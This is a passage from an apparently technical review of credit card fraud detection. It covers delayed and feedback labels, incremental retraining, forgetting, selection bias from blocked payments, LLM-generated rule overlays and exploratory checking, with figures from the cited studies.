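The bank can also add feedback labels, which are more recent than delayed ones, to the training window. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this with seven days of feedback and eight days of delayed labels. On the 2014–2015 data, card precision (CPk) was 0.25, the same as with delayed labels alone.

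A rough calculation shows how little of the feedback reaches each tree in the forest. Eight days of delayed labels cover about 1.48 million payments, of which some 3,550 are frauds. Each tree trains on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, so it uses about one genuine payment in 400. If the past week's false alarms contribute 2,000 genuine payments, only about five of them will reach any one tree. Yet these payments are especially instructive, because the previous classifier mistook them for fraud.

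Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one classifier on Q days of feedback labels and another on M days of delayed labels, then average their scores. With δ = 7, M = 8 and Q = 15, the cycle around day 100 runs as follows.

1. On the evening of day 100, the bank trains the feedback classifier F on the feedback labels from days 86 to 100.
2. It trains the delayed-label classifier D on all payments from days 86 to 93, the latest eight days whose waiting period has ended.
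3. On day 101, both classifiers score every payment x, and the system combines the two scores: P(fraud | x) = α P_F(fraud | x) + (1 − α) P_D(fraud | x), with α = 0.5.
4. The cards with the highest combined scores go to the investigators.
5. On the evening of day 101, the new feedback and the delayed labels for day 94 arrive, both windows move forward by one day, and the bank trains both classifiers again.

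Classifier D can be a single forest trained on the whole window or an ensemble of eight daily forests. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. That version used only the latest δ days of feedback, because the delayed labels already include anything older. The later version deliberately uses the payments on checked cards from days 86 to 93 twice, once in each classifier.

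With averaging, a payment almost always needs a high score from both classifiers to become an alert. Alerts come from the very top of the ranking, where combined scores are close to 1. With α = 0.5, a payment can reach a combined score of 0.95 only if both scores are at least 0.90, since neither can exceed 1. This compensates for a weakness of the feedback classifier, which has trained almost entirely on cards that looked suspicious and may misjudge ordinary purchases. If it gives a routine supermarket payment 0.7 and classifier D gives it 0.02, the average is 0.36 and the payment does not become an alert. But averaging can also delay the response to a new kind of fraud. If the feedback classifier gives such a fraud 0.95 and classifier D, which has no examples of it yet, gives it 0.2, the average is 0.575 and the payment does not become an alert either.

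Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on both their datasets. In a second round, they lengthened the verification latency to 15 days and the windows to M = 15 and Q = 30. The table gives the average CPk.

| Classifier | 2013, δ = 7 | 2014–2015, δ = 7 | 2013, δ = 15 | 2014–2015, δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, scores averaged | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
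| Feedback labels only | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Idealised: true labels of all payments in the latest δ days | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| One window mixing both label types | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Never updated | – | – | 0.20 | 0.23 |

In the 2014–2015 data with a seven-day latency, the combined method led investigators to 37 defrauded cards a day among the 100 they checked, against 25 for the mixed window. The ensemble version led them to 39, against 26 for its counterpart. The ensemble comparison is cleaner because both systems average eight daily models and a feedback classifier, and differ in the weight of the feedback classifier, which is one half in the new method and one ninth in the other. The results are not comparable across the two experiments, since the classifier trained only on feedback led to 36 cards in the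 ensemble experiment and 32 in the window experiment.

Most of the gain came from the feedback labels. When labels arrived 15 days late, a classifier trained once and never updated scored 0.23 on the 2014–2015 data, and one retrained daily on the delayed labels scored 0.24. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two, but the published scores are clear.) On the 2013 data, the scores were 0.20 and 0.24. Daily retraining on delayed labels therefore found one to four more defrauded cards per 100 checked, and adding the feedback classifier found another 14 in both periods.

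Freshness is only part of the reason, because the classifier trained only on feedback beat the idealised classifier in all four columns, even though the idealised one had the true label of every recent payment. Feedback labels also concentrate on payments near the top of the ranking, where the classifier has to separate fraud from genuine payments that look odd. Consistent with this, reweighting the feedback to resemble ordinary traffic lowered card precision, while doubling the feedback window to 30 days raised it.

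These figures come from replaying historical payments, with the recorded labels used in place of investigators' answers. Card precision also varied widely from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.18. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that the differences between classifiers were statistically significant, but acknowledge that the training sets of consecutive days overlap, which can make such tests overstate significance. A gap of 14 cards per 100 in two separate periods is still convincing, unlike a gap of one card.

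They also looked for a better value of α than 0.5. Adjusting α daily based on each classifier's performance the day before did not help. They then simulated perfect hindsight by trying nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 for each day and keeping the best. Even this hardly improved precision, and the best values averaged about 0.52. Precision fell steadily towards both extremes. A classifier with a weight of 0.1 has little influence on which cards the investigators check, so it gets few of the labels that would improve it.

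To test the response to a sudden change, the researchers built ten short streams, each joining two non-consecutive months. They measured the drop in CPk from the first month to the second as a percentage of its value in the first. CPk fell by 7.7% for the combined method and 12.5% for the window of delayed labels. Some of each drop may only reflect fewer frauds in the second month, but the comparison is fair because both methods were tested on the same streams.

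Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that more feedback guarantees better detection. When they let investigators check 300 cards a day instead of 100, the normalised CPk of the combined method rose from 0.40 to 0.48. But the classifier trained only on delayed labels, which uses no feedback, improved about as much, from 0.26 to 0.35. The improvement probably came from checking more cards, which catches a larger share of the day's frauds whatever the classifier has learned.

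### Updating a model instead of replacing it

Instead of discarding the classifier each evening, a bank can continue training it. This is called incremental learning, and it suits neural networks, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes each weight w in small steps that reduce the network's error E:

w_new = w_old − η × ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. If the network starts from yesterday's weights, one pass over the newest day of labelled payments is enough. The bank does not have to decide when an old payment stops counting, because its influence fades as later steps change the same weights. But nobody sets the speed of this fading directly, and it can differ from one type of fraud to another.

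Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, compared incremental updates with full retraining on more than 50 million online card payments from five months. All the models used the network design that the payment processor Worldline had in production. The researchers trained them on two months of payments and tested them on 70 consecutive days, with labels arriving seven days late. In the table, "retrained" means trained from scratch on the latest two months, and precision is the share of the first 100 alerts that were frauds.

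| Scheme | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision in first 100 alerts | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 6.7% | 20.4% | – |
| Retrained every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2% | 91 seconds |
| Retrained every day | 10.0% | 22.8% | 95 seconds |
| Updated every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3% | 42 seconds |
| Updated every 7 days | 10.3% | 23.0% | 10 seconds |
| Updated every day | 10.2% | 23.2% | 0.5 seconds |

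Daily incremental updates were as accurate as full daily retraining and about 190 times faster. The speed matters little to a bank that trains one model a night, since it can spare 95 seconds. Storage is a better reason to choose incremental updates, because full retraining requires the bank to keep two months of payments, while an incrementally updated network needs each day's payments only once. Lebichot and colleagues point out that storing less data reduces a company's exposure under European data protection law.

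Label recency does not explain all the differences in the table. The network retrained every 30 days and the one updated every 30 days had equally recent labels, but the areas under their curves were 6.5% and 9.7%. Each update ended with a pass over only the newest payments, which may give them more weight than they get in a two-month training set, but the experiment did not test this. The schemes differ less in how many frauds investigators would find. The best one finds about three more per 100 alerts than a network that was never updated. All the schemes also ignored labels from the latest seven days, including any feedback, and feedback produced most of the improvement in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' experiments.

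Averaging ten networks raised precision to 24.4%, and training them to disagree raised it to 26.2%, the best result in the study. The technique, called negative correlation learning, adds a penalty to the error of each network i:

p_i = (F_i − F) × Σ_{j≠i} (F_j − F)

Here F_i is the network's score for a payment and F is the average score of all ten. Since the differences from an average add up to zero, the sum over the other networks equals −(F_i − F), and the penalty becomes −(F_i − F)². A network therefore lowers its error by moving its score away from the average, as long as it does not lose too much accuracy. Averaging leaves fewer mistakes when the networks make different ones.

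Other evidence favours full retraining. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) compared models that learn from one example at a time with models that train on whole batches, using a fraud dataset with delayed labels. The best batch model was XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. It consistently beat the best one-at-a-time model, an adaptive random forest, over eight months. The one-at-a-time models did particularly badly when nothing was done about the rarity of fraud. Lebichot and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only how they updated it, so their result isolates the effect of updating. The 2024 comparison is closer to the choice a bank faces between the best available models of each kind. A bank that already uses a neural network can update it incrementally without losing accuracy,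 but one that uses boosted trees such as XGBoost has little reason to switch.

Updating a model without labels would avoid the delay, but it works poorly for cards. Lebichot and colleagues also tested a network that learns to reproduce ordinary payments and flags those it reproduces badly. Even with daily updates, only 9.2% of its first 100 alerts were frauds. Such a model may still be useful alongside others. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined an anomaly detector and a network-based model with XGBoost to find fraudulent cheque deposits. After a simulated shift in the data, the combination had an F1 score of 83.8%, against 82.8% for XGBoost alone. This one-point gain is weak evidence, because the deposits were synthetic and the researchers set the weights of the three models according to their performance on the test data, which favours the combination.

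### How often to retrain

A systematic comparison of retraining schedules comes from outside card payments. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated streams of data in which the relation between features and labels changed halfway through. Three rules decided when to retrain a simple linear classifier:

- at fixed intervals
- when the recent error rate passed a threshold
- when a detector called ADWIN found that the error rate had changed between two parts of a recent window

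Each rule could use only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream, and every new model took effect after a delay. If the classifier stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining at fixed intervals worked best, except when the data alternated between two states, where the two triggered rules did better. In the synthetic streams, fixed intervals beat the triggered rules by 8.6 percentage points of accuracy after an abrupt change and by 9.8 to 16 points after a gradual one. The threshold rule had used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the change, and ADWIN missed gradual change. If the classifier also learned from every new example, the retraining schedule made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons.

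Dasari wanted to include the IEEE-CIS online shopping transactions but rejected them after a preliminary check. Although 190 of the 428 features shifted between the first and second half of the data, the shift did not consistently make the classifier worse. Frauds were also so rare that the error rate fluctuated, and ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. This supports using a fixed schedule for card fraud. The finding that the schedule hardly matters for a model that keeps learning applies less well to card fraud, because the simulated labels arrived immediately, while a card classifier cannot learn from a missed fraud until someone reports it.

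The simulations also showed that retrainings can be scheduled too close together. A budget of 20 retrainings over 10,000 examples allows one every 500. If training and deployment together take as long as 520 examples take to arrive, the next retraining falls due before the previous model is in service. Dasari's system skipped such retrainings, so only half of the planned ones took place. A bank that scheduled retraining every night but spent two days checking each new model before using it would have the same problem, and would update its classifier every second night at most.

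### Forgetting and the return of old frauds

All these methods eventually lose old frauds, which is harmful if fraudsters return to them. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), a review of research on money laundering, warns that launderers could return to an older technique that a model no longer recognises. Card fraud has the same problem, and successful detection makes it worse. Once a classifier reliably catches a technique, fraudsters abandon it, its frauds disappear from the recent data, and the bank trains the next classifiers without them. Unless a hand-written rule still covers the technique, it will work again after the last examples have left the training window. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) includes the first step of this process in a general model of how e-commerce companies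 fight fraud. It uses the term adversarial drift for the changes that fraudsters make in response to decisions by the detection system or its investigators.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses card fraud to illustrate that a system may not need to remember techniques that new security measures have made impossible. Chip technology has sharply reduced British losses from counterfeit cards, but if a classifier completely forgot the pattern of counterfeit fraud, the method would become attractive again wherever merchants still accept magnetic stripes.

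The most direct way to keep a model able to detect old types of fraud is to keep old frauds in its training data. Because frauds are scarce and genuine payments are not, a bank can train on three months of frauds and only eight days of genuine payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe several versions of this approach in their earlier paper. Some methods include all past frauds in every new training set. REA keeps only the old frauds that match the current pattern, based on their nearest neighbours. Another method also keeps the genuine payments that the previous model misclassified.

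Keeping old frauds in the training set distorts the data. With 90 days of frauds and eight of genuine payments, fraud looks about eleven times as common as it is, and a method that gangs dropped two months ago looks as common as one they use today. Old frauds may also resemble new genuine payments. If thieves bought €200 phones online in September, those examples will raise the fraud scores of honest Christmas shoppers in December.

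Techniques that generate artificial frauds by blending real ones have the same weakness. *When Does Oversampling Help?* warns that if labels are late, the artificial examples come from an outdated pattern and can reinforce it. The study compared nine classifiers that oversample frauds in this or similar ways with six that do not, on six synthetic and six real streams. It also tested an alternative called re-evaluation, which rescores an example with a newer model while its label is still missing. A bank using it would rescore last week's unlabelled payments every night, too late to stop them but in time to block the card. Adding oversampling to re-evaluation gave a detectable benefit in only one configuration of the real data.

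The card payments among those real streams are weak evidence about a bank's situation. They come from a public extract that covers only two days, and the longest label delay in the experiment was 1% of the stream, or about half an hour of payments, while real labels take weeks to arrive.

Neural networks that learn incrementally can lose old patterns quickly, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, measured it on five months of Worldline payments, mostly from 2018. They saved the state of the network after each daily update and tested every version on every day. Let M(i, j) be the precision on day i of a network that has received updates up to day j. Because labels arrive seven days late, the network first trains on the payments of day i at the update on day i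 + 7, when its precision on that day should be at its best. The loss from later updates, which they call regret, is

R(i, j) = (M(i, i + 7) − M(i, j)) / M(i, i + 7)

If precision on the payments of 1 July is 30% just after the network trains on them and 24% a month later, the regret is (30 − 24) / 30 = 0.2.

The 13 methods tested include several that limit how much the network changes or replay earlier payments to it. The table lists some of the 13 from most to least stable. Total time covers all the updates in the test.

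| Method | How it limits forgetting | Precision in first 100 alerts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental moment matching | averages the new weights with those from earlier days | 23.2% | 31 minutes |
| Experience replay | mixes stored old payments into each update | 23.4% | 20 minutes |
| Generative replay | mixes in artificial old payments from a second network | 24.0% | 23 minutes |
| Ten frozen networks | updates only the last layer of each network | 25.4% | 89 minutes |
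| Ten networks trained to disagree | no specific protection | 26.2% | 126 minutes |
| Plain incremental updates | no protection | 23.0% | 19 minutes |
| Elastic weight consolidation | penalises changes to the most important weights | 24.2% | 657 minutes |

The bottom row is surprising because elastic weight consolidation was designed to prevent forgetting. Lebichot and colleagues explain that they had tuned each method for precision on new payments, which weakened this protection. Regret can also mislead, because it compares a network only with its own best result. A network whose precision on a given day falls from 30% to 24% has a regret of 0.2, while one that falls from 22% to 21% has a regret of 0.05. The second network counts as more stable, although it is worse at catching the old frauds.

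Worldline's experts ranked methods by precision on current payments, then by stability when precision was similar. On that basis, Lebichot and colleagues recommended the ensemble of frozen networks, in which only the last layer adapts and the fixed layers keep what they learned from the first two months of data. They found that training on some days' payments lastingly worsened the ordinary network's predictions, while the frozen networks recovered sooner because most of their weights had not changed. The fixed layers will eventually become outdated, but the test was too short to show when a bank would have to retrain them.

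Replaying stored payments was among the most stable methods, but Lebichot and colleagues consider it incompatible with European rules on how long companies may keep personal data. The same objection may apply to carrying old frauds forward for months. Replaying artificial payments avoids the problem, and in this test it preserved old patterns about as well as replaying real ones. But the test covered less than three months of payments after the initial training, so the oldest frauds that a network could forget were only weeks old. Lebichot and colleagues did not test whether any of these methods would still recognise one Christmas's frauds the following December, and left that question for longer streams of payments.

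## Payments that never receive a label

Every retraining scheme described so far relies on labels that eventually arrive. Blocked payments never get a label, and payments that nobody checks or disputes count as genuine by default. The current model largely determines which payments fall into these two groups, so it affects the data used to train the next model.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) gives one company's thresholds from autumn 2019. A random forest scored each payment from 0 to 1000. The company automatically approved payments scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total), automatically rejected those scoring 617 or more (3.2%), and sent most of the rest to analysts. It therefore had no outcome for at least 3.2% of payments, plus any that the analysts rejected.

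### How a fraud pattern stays unlearned

Suppose a gang starts buying €20 gift cards with stolen card details, 30 a day, from a bank that handles 160,000 payments a day and can investigate 100 cards a day. The classifier has no examples of this method and gives the purchases a score of 0.05, while the hundredth card on the day's list has a score of 0.9. No investigator sees the gang's purchases, so the evening's feedback labels include none of them, and the next classifier gives them 0.05 again. The classifier can learn the method only if cardholders dispute the charges, and they can easily overlook a €20 charge.

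Soemers, Brys and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* that fraudsters can deliberately create this situation by changing their behaviour until the model's scores are low. If the bank waits 30 days for disputes, the gang takes €18,000 before the first delayed labels reach the training data, and it can continue for longer if few victims complain.

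Blocking causes a different failure, because the bank never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Suppose the bank blocks all 100 orders a day for gift cards over €300, of which 70 are fraudulent. If the gang then moves on, the bank's labels don't reflect the change, so it keeps refusing 30 honest customers a day. If the bank instead trains a new model on approved payments alone, that model has no examples of the fraud and may let it through. Old frauds can also drop out of a training window when gangs abandon a method, but blocking can remove a fraud from the training data while the gang is still attempting it.

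*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the general problem of a published model that changes both how people behave and which outcomes the decision-maker sees. In one example, the error measured only on accepted cases keeps falling as the model's parameter rises, so a learner that minimises this error pushes the parameter to an extreme value. A bank can have the same problem if it judges a model only by payments that earlier models approved.

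### Why reweighting the labels failed

Statisticians have a standard correction for selection bias, called importance weighting. If young people are half as likely as others to answer a survey, the analyst counts each young respondent twice. For payments, let s be 1 if a payment is in the labelled set and 0 if it is not. Each labelled payment with features x and label y gets the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

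A labeled payment's weight is the overall chance that a payment gets a label, divided by the chance for a payment of its kind. If the bank labels one payment in 1,000, a payment that had an 80% chance of being labeled gets a weight of 0.00125, and one that had a 2% chance gets 0.05, or 40 times as much. In theory, the weighted set of labeled payments resembles ordinary traffic.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this correction to the classifier they had trained only on feedback labels. Its card precision (CPk) fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on the 2014–2015 data and from 0.32 to 0.25 on the 2013 data. They explain the drop by noting that investigators are more likely to check payments that look like fraud, so the correction gives those payments less weight. The classifier therefore learns less from the examples that resemble the next day's alerts, which are the payments it most needs to rank correctly.

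The weights did not improve the ranking of ordinary traffic either. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.85 in one period and from 0.89 to 0.85 in the other. Part of the drop may have occurred because the weighted run used a different kind of random forest, one that accepts weights. But the weighting code worked in a control experiment. When the researchers replaced the feedback with randomly chosen payments over €500, so that selection depended on the amount and not on fraud, the weighted classifier beat the unweighted one.

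Importance weighting also cannot correct for payments that have no chance of being checked, even with better estimates. These payments never enter the labelled set, so they cannot be given a larger weight. In the gift-card example, the weighted set would still contain none of the gang's purchases.

### Retraining on approved payments at eBay

The online marketplace eBay approves a small control group of payments regardless of score, so that every payment in the group can produce an outcome. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this group to measure what happens when a company retrains on the payments that its filters let through.

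They trained a model that combined boosted trees with a random forest on a sample of approved payments from October and November 2025. They then compared several ways of updating it, using control-group payments from 1 January to 7 March 2026. The table gives the change from the original model on two measures, in percentage points, averaged over several score cut-offs. Recall at equal precision is the share of frauds caught when the alerts are at least as accurate as the original model's. Precision at equal recall is the share of alerts that are fraud when the model catches at least as many frauds as the original. The public benchmark concerns bank-account fraud and has seven test sets, so its columns give ranges.

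| Update | Recall at equal precision, eBay | Precision at equal recall, eBay | Recall, benchmark | Precision, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small extra training round | −7.69 | −2.85 | not tested | not tested |
| 100 extra rounds | −46.39 | −34.80 | −0.39 to −0.04 | −0.29 to +0.32 |
| Full retraining | −46.39 | −41.73 | −0.75 to +0.09 | +0.08 to +0.71 |
| Original model plus rules | +2.26 | +1.60 | −0.13 to +0.27 | +0.02 to +0.30 |

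On eBay's data, even the lightest update made the model worse, and the two heavier ones did not reach the original model's precision at any cut-off. Retraining did not cause this harm on the benchmark, where training and test payments come from the same population. Full retraining raised precision there more than the rules did, but slightly lowered recall on six of the seven test sets.

Selection bias cannot be the whole reason the retrained model failed, although Qu and colleagues blame it. They argue that no training setting can turn biased examples into an unbiased signal. But the original model had also trained only on approved payments, and its precision was 30% to 56% across the six cut-offs, averaging about 42%. Full retraining lowered precision by 41.73 points, to almost zero. Recent data with the same bias should not have done so much damage. Qu and colleagues also describe December's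 payments, like the test payments, as coming from the control group. If the extra training used December, its new examples had not passed through the filters, and something else, such as too few examples, must have caused part of the harm. The experiment is stronger evidence that this retraining procedure failed than that selection bias was the cause.

### Rules on top of a frozen model

The method that improved results in eBay's test leaves the model unchanged and corrects its scores with rules written by language models. It works in four steps.

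1. Software summarises the model's trees and measures how far each feature raises the scores of known frauds. The features that contribute little are the model's weak points.
2. Three language models read the summary, each in ten separate attempts. The prompt tells them to reason like a fraudster who knows which features the model watches, and to write rules that rely mainly on the others.
3. A program drops rules that do not run, duplicate others or match payments with no more fraud than average. For the rest it computes the lift, the fraud rate among matching payments divided by the rate among payments with similar scores.
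4. The system adjusts the score of each new payment by the lifts of the rules that match it, and averages the results over all the attempts.

In step 4, p is the original score expressed as a number between 0 and 1, R_k is 1 if rule k matches the payment and 0 if not, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(p_new) = logit(p) + Σ_k ln(lift_k) × R_k

Each matching rule thus multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by its lift. A payment with p = 0.98 has odds of 49, and a matching rule with a lift of 3 raises them to 147, so p_new is 0.993. Switching off the overlay's rules restores the original score. People can also read the rules. One matches payments from certain types of buyer when the same delivery address has had many failed payments in the past 14 days, a sign that someone is testing stolen cards. This rule had a lift of 71.6 in the calibration data.

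The gains of 2.26 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.90) and 1.60 points (1.28 to 2.04) are small but probably not due to chance, since both intervals exclude zero. They depend on pooling the three language models. Used alone, one model gained 3.88 points of recall on eBay's data and another lost 0.28, and their order was reversed on the public benchmark.

Qu and colleagues also replayed the method on an older model that eBay had used in production. They fitted the rules on data from February 2026 and kept them fixed from March to September. Precision at equal recall rose every month, by between 2.4 points (June) and 8.8 points (September), and by 5.64 points overall. The interval included zero in May and June. Recall at equal precision rose by 13.18 points overall. At lower cut-offs, where the model raises more alerts, the rules made the results slightly worse.

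September's gain is the least certain, because the researchers collected the labels in October. At Ant International, a third of fraud labels took more than 30 days to arrive. The same labels were missing for both systems, so the comparison remains fair, but it gives more weight to frauds that victims report quickly.

The study is entirely offline and eBay has not deployed the overlay, so the results cannot reflect fraudsters who adapt to its rules. Qu and colleagues did not test importance-weighted training, which they call the principled remedy, because the filter that selects the payments is a separate model and the procedure could not use its scores. They also did not compare the language models with ordinary programs that search data for rules.

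### Inferring the missing outcomes

A bank that cannot observe an outcome can try to estimate it. One approach treats unchecked payments as unlabelled instead of genuine. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that a fraud label is always right and that a fraud goes unrecorded with probability η. If p is the true probability that a payment is fraudulent, the chance of seeing a fraud label is

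P(label = fraud) = (1 − η) × p

If 20% of frauds go unrecorded and 0.16% of payments have a fraud label, the true rate is 0.16% / 0.8 = 0.2%. But the model assumes that η is the same for every payment, so the correction divides every probability by the same number. The ranking does not change, and investigators check the same 100 cards. To put the gift-card gang on the list, the bank would need to know that the gang's frauds go unrecorded more often than others, and it does not have that information.

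Lenders have the same problem, which they call reject inference, because they see repayment only from the applicants they accept. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not identify the effect that the published correction adjusts for. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall collapses. This is a particular danger with card fraud because frauds are so rare.

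The eBay team's *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to decide whether to block a payment before the card issuer authorises it and, if not, whether to block it afterwards. For 2.06 million approved payments, the agent's reward depended on the real outcome. Another 3.91 million payments had no outcome because older systems had blocked them, so for these a language model wrote a formula that based the reward on risk scores.

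They trained on payments from February 2026, chose the best formula on those from March, and tested on those from April to July, measuring precision weighted by payment value. At 80%, 85% and 90% recall, the agent beat one trained only on approved payments by 4.7, 2.4 and 3.0 points. It beat eBay's existing model by 6.8 points on average. At 80% recall, the new agent led the agent trained only on approved payments in all four months, but at 90% it trailed in three of them.

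Qu and colleagues offered the language model 14 signals for the reward formula, including the old scores that had caused the blocks. They hoped that disagreement between old and new scores would reveal mistaken blocks, but the chosen formula does not use the old scores. It rewards the agent for blocking a payment when the newest model's score is above a threshold, which varies with the type of buyer, and for passing it when the score is below. The agent already receives the newest scores as inputs, so on the blocked payments it learned mainly to follow the newest model rather than anything new about which payments were fraudulent. Qu and colleagues warn against treating these rewards as labels, since the method can pass on the old system's bias.

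### SR-Fraud

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, combines a language model with rules that change every week. The model reads a payment together with up to 15 of the customer's earlier ones and assigns a risk level from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments at levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a second agent studies the known errors and suggests conditions for new rules. A fixed program builds rules from these conditions, tests them against known outcomes and keeps those that pass. The rules can change only borderline decisions, by blocking a payment at level 3 or releasing one at level 4.

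Customers can report a missed fraud, but no label reveals a mistaken block. SR-Fraud therefore uses similar level-3 payments, which it let through and whose outcomes are known, to estimate the effect of a release. The researchers could check this estimate because all their test payments had gone through. Using the true outcomes would have produced nearly the same release rules and raised recall by 2.7 points.

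The test data cover 16,140 payments over nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. The researchers kept every fraud but only a sample of genuine payments, so the 5% fraud rate is much higher than in real traffic. They replayed the weeks in order, with outcomes available two weeks late. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the full system had 7.3 percentage points higher recall and 5.4 points higher precision than the same model without rules.

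SR-Fraud compares less favourably with ordinary retraining. It caught 8.1 points more fraud than CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that the researchers retrained every month, but it also blocked 6.08% of payments, against 5% for CatBoost. When each blocked 982 payments, SR-Fraud's lead in recall shrank to 3.7 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 10.4. None of its advantages over the retrained CatBoost was statistically significant.

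In the eighth week, a coordinated group launched a sudden attack of 206 small fraudulent payments. When both systems blocked the same number of payments, SR-Fraud caught 24 points more of the attack than the retrained trees. This advantage came from comparing each payment with the customer's history, not from the rules, because outcomes from that week arrived only after the replay ended. Updating the rules during the nine weeks added little. Compared with rules frozen at the start, it raised the F1 score by 0.4 points and the share of fraud value recovered by 4.3 points.

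In live use, weekly learning would also run into the problem it is meant to solve, because once a rule blocks a kind of payment, the system stops receiving outcomes for that kind and has little new evidence for dropping the rule if it was wrong. Tan and colleagues at Coinbase re-examine every rule each week, but retire one only if its precision looks too low on recent data and it fails a repeat of its original test.

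### Checking payments in order to learn

Investigators can obtain missing labels by checking some payments that do not look suspicious. If 30 of 160,000 payments were gang purchases, 100 random checks a day would find one about every 53 days. Checking a well-chosen group works better. If the gang's purchases were all among 600 small gift-card orders, five checks a day in that group would find one about every four days. Those five checks would otherwise have gone to high-scoring cards. At the 37% precision of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' best method, diverting them would mean missing at most about two defrauded cards a day.

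Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploration (gathering information) and exploitation (using the information one already has). *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) states that fully random labelling is not feasible in any live system, because the checks that provide labels are also the ones that stop fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine.

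Soemers and colleagues treated the choice of which payments to check as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must balance trying new ones against playing the best so far. A decision tree sorts payments into groups with similar expected fraud losses, and each group acts as a machine. About 100 small models estimate what a check in each group will yield. For every check, the system picks one of these models at random and uses its estimates to choose a group. As soon as the result arrives, without waiting for the evening, the system updates each model with a probability of one half. The models give similar estimates where data are plentiful but differ where data are scarce, so the system sometimes checks groups that the other models would skip.

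One test used the public extract of 284,807 real card payments from two days, 492 of them fraudulent, with one check every 800 seconds, or about 216 in total. Another used a simulator in which a new fraudster replaces each one that a model catches, so the remaining fraudsters are those the model misses. The table gives the share of checks that found fraud.

| Payments | XGBoost | Random forest | Bandit |
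|---|---|---|---|
| Real, two days | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Simulated, fraudsters facing random checks | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Simulated, fraudsters facing XGBoost | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Simulated, fraudsters facing the bandit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

XGBoost's precision dropped from 0.18 to 0.03 when it faced fraudsters who had survived its own checks. The bandit's precision also fell, from 0.52 to 0.33, but remained far higher. These results do not isolate the value of exploration, because the bandit learned after every check while the two tree models stayed fixed during each test. Soemers and colleagues did not include a system that learned just as fast but always chose the highest score, and such a system might have done as well.

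*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of exploration, though for insurance claims. It compares always investigating the claim with the highest predicted fraud probability to picking a claim at random, with chances proportional to that probability.

In their simulation, two characteristics between 0 and 1 determine fraud, each with a true weight of 1. The deterministic strategy always picked claims in which both characteristics were 1. Only the sum of the weights can be learned from such claims, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit them equally well. After 1,000 investigations in each of 50 runs, this strategy had settled on wrong weights, while the random strategy had found the right ones.

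This demonstration does not prove that deterministic selection fails. Revelas and colleagues prove that a company may update its model as if it had chosen claims at random, if the choice depends only on past observations. They also prove that a strategy finds the true weights under a general condition, but that condition is hard to check. A simpler version, which requires enough variety among the chosen claims, is a conjecture, and they leave the proof for their random strategy to future work.

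Choosing payments to check at random, in proportion to risk, would reduce the fraud detected at a bank more than at an insurer, because a bank has so many ordinary payments. Suppose 1,000 payments a day each have a 20% chance of being fraudulent and the other 159,000 each have a 0.1% chance. If the bank checks 100 of the riskiest, it finds about 20 frauds. If it chooses 100 at random in proportion to risk, about 44 of the checks go to low-risk payments and find almost no fraud, and the bank finds about 11 frauds with the other 56. A bank would do better to reserve a few checks for exploration and use the rest on the riskiest payments.

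### The price of approving risky payments

Exploratory checks provide labels only for payments that the bank approved. To learn about the payments it blocks, the bank has to let some of them through, as eBay does with its control group. Tax and colleagues explain that an approved payment shows either that a block would have lost a genuine sale or how much a block would have saved by stopping fraud, whereas a blocked payment shows neither.

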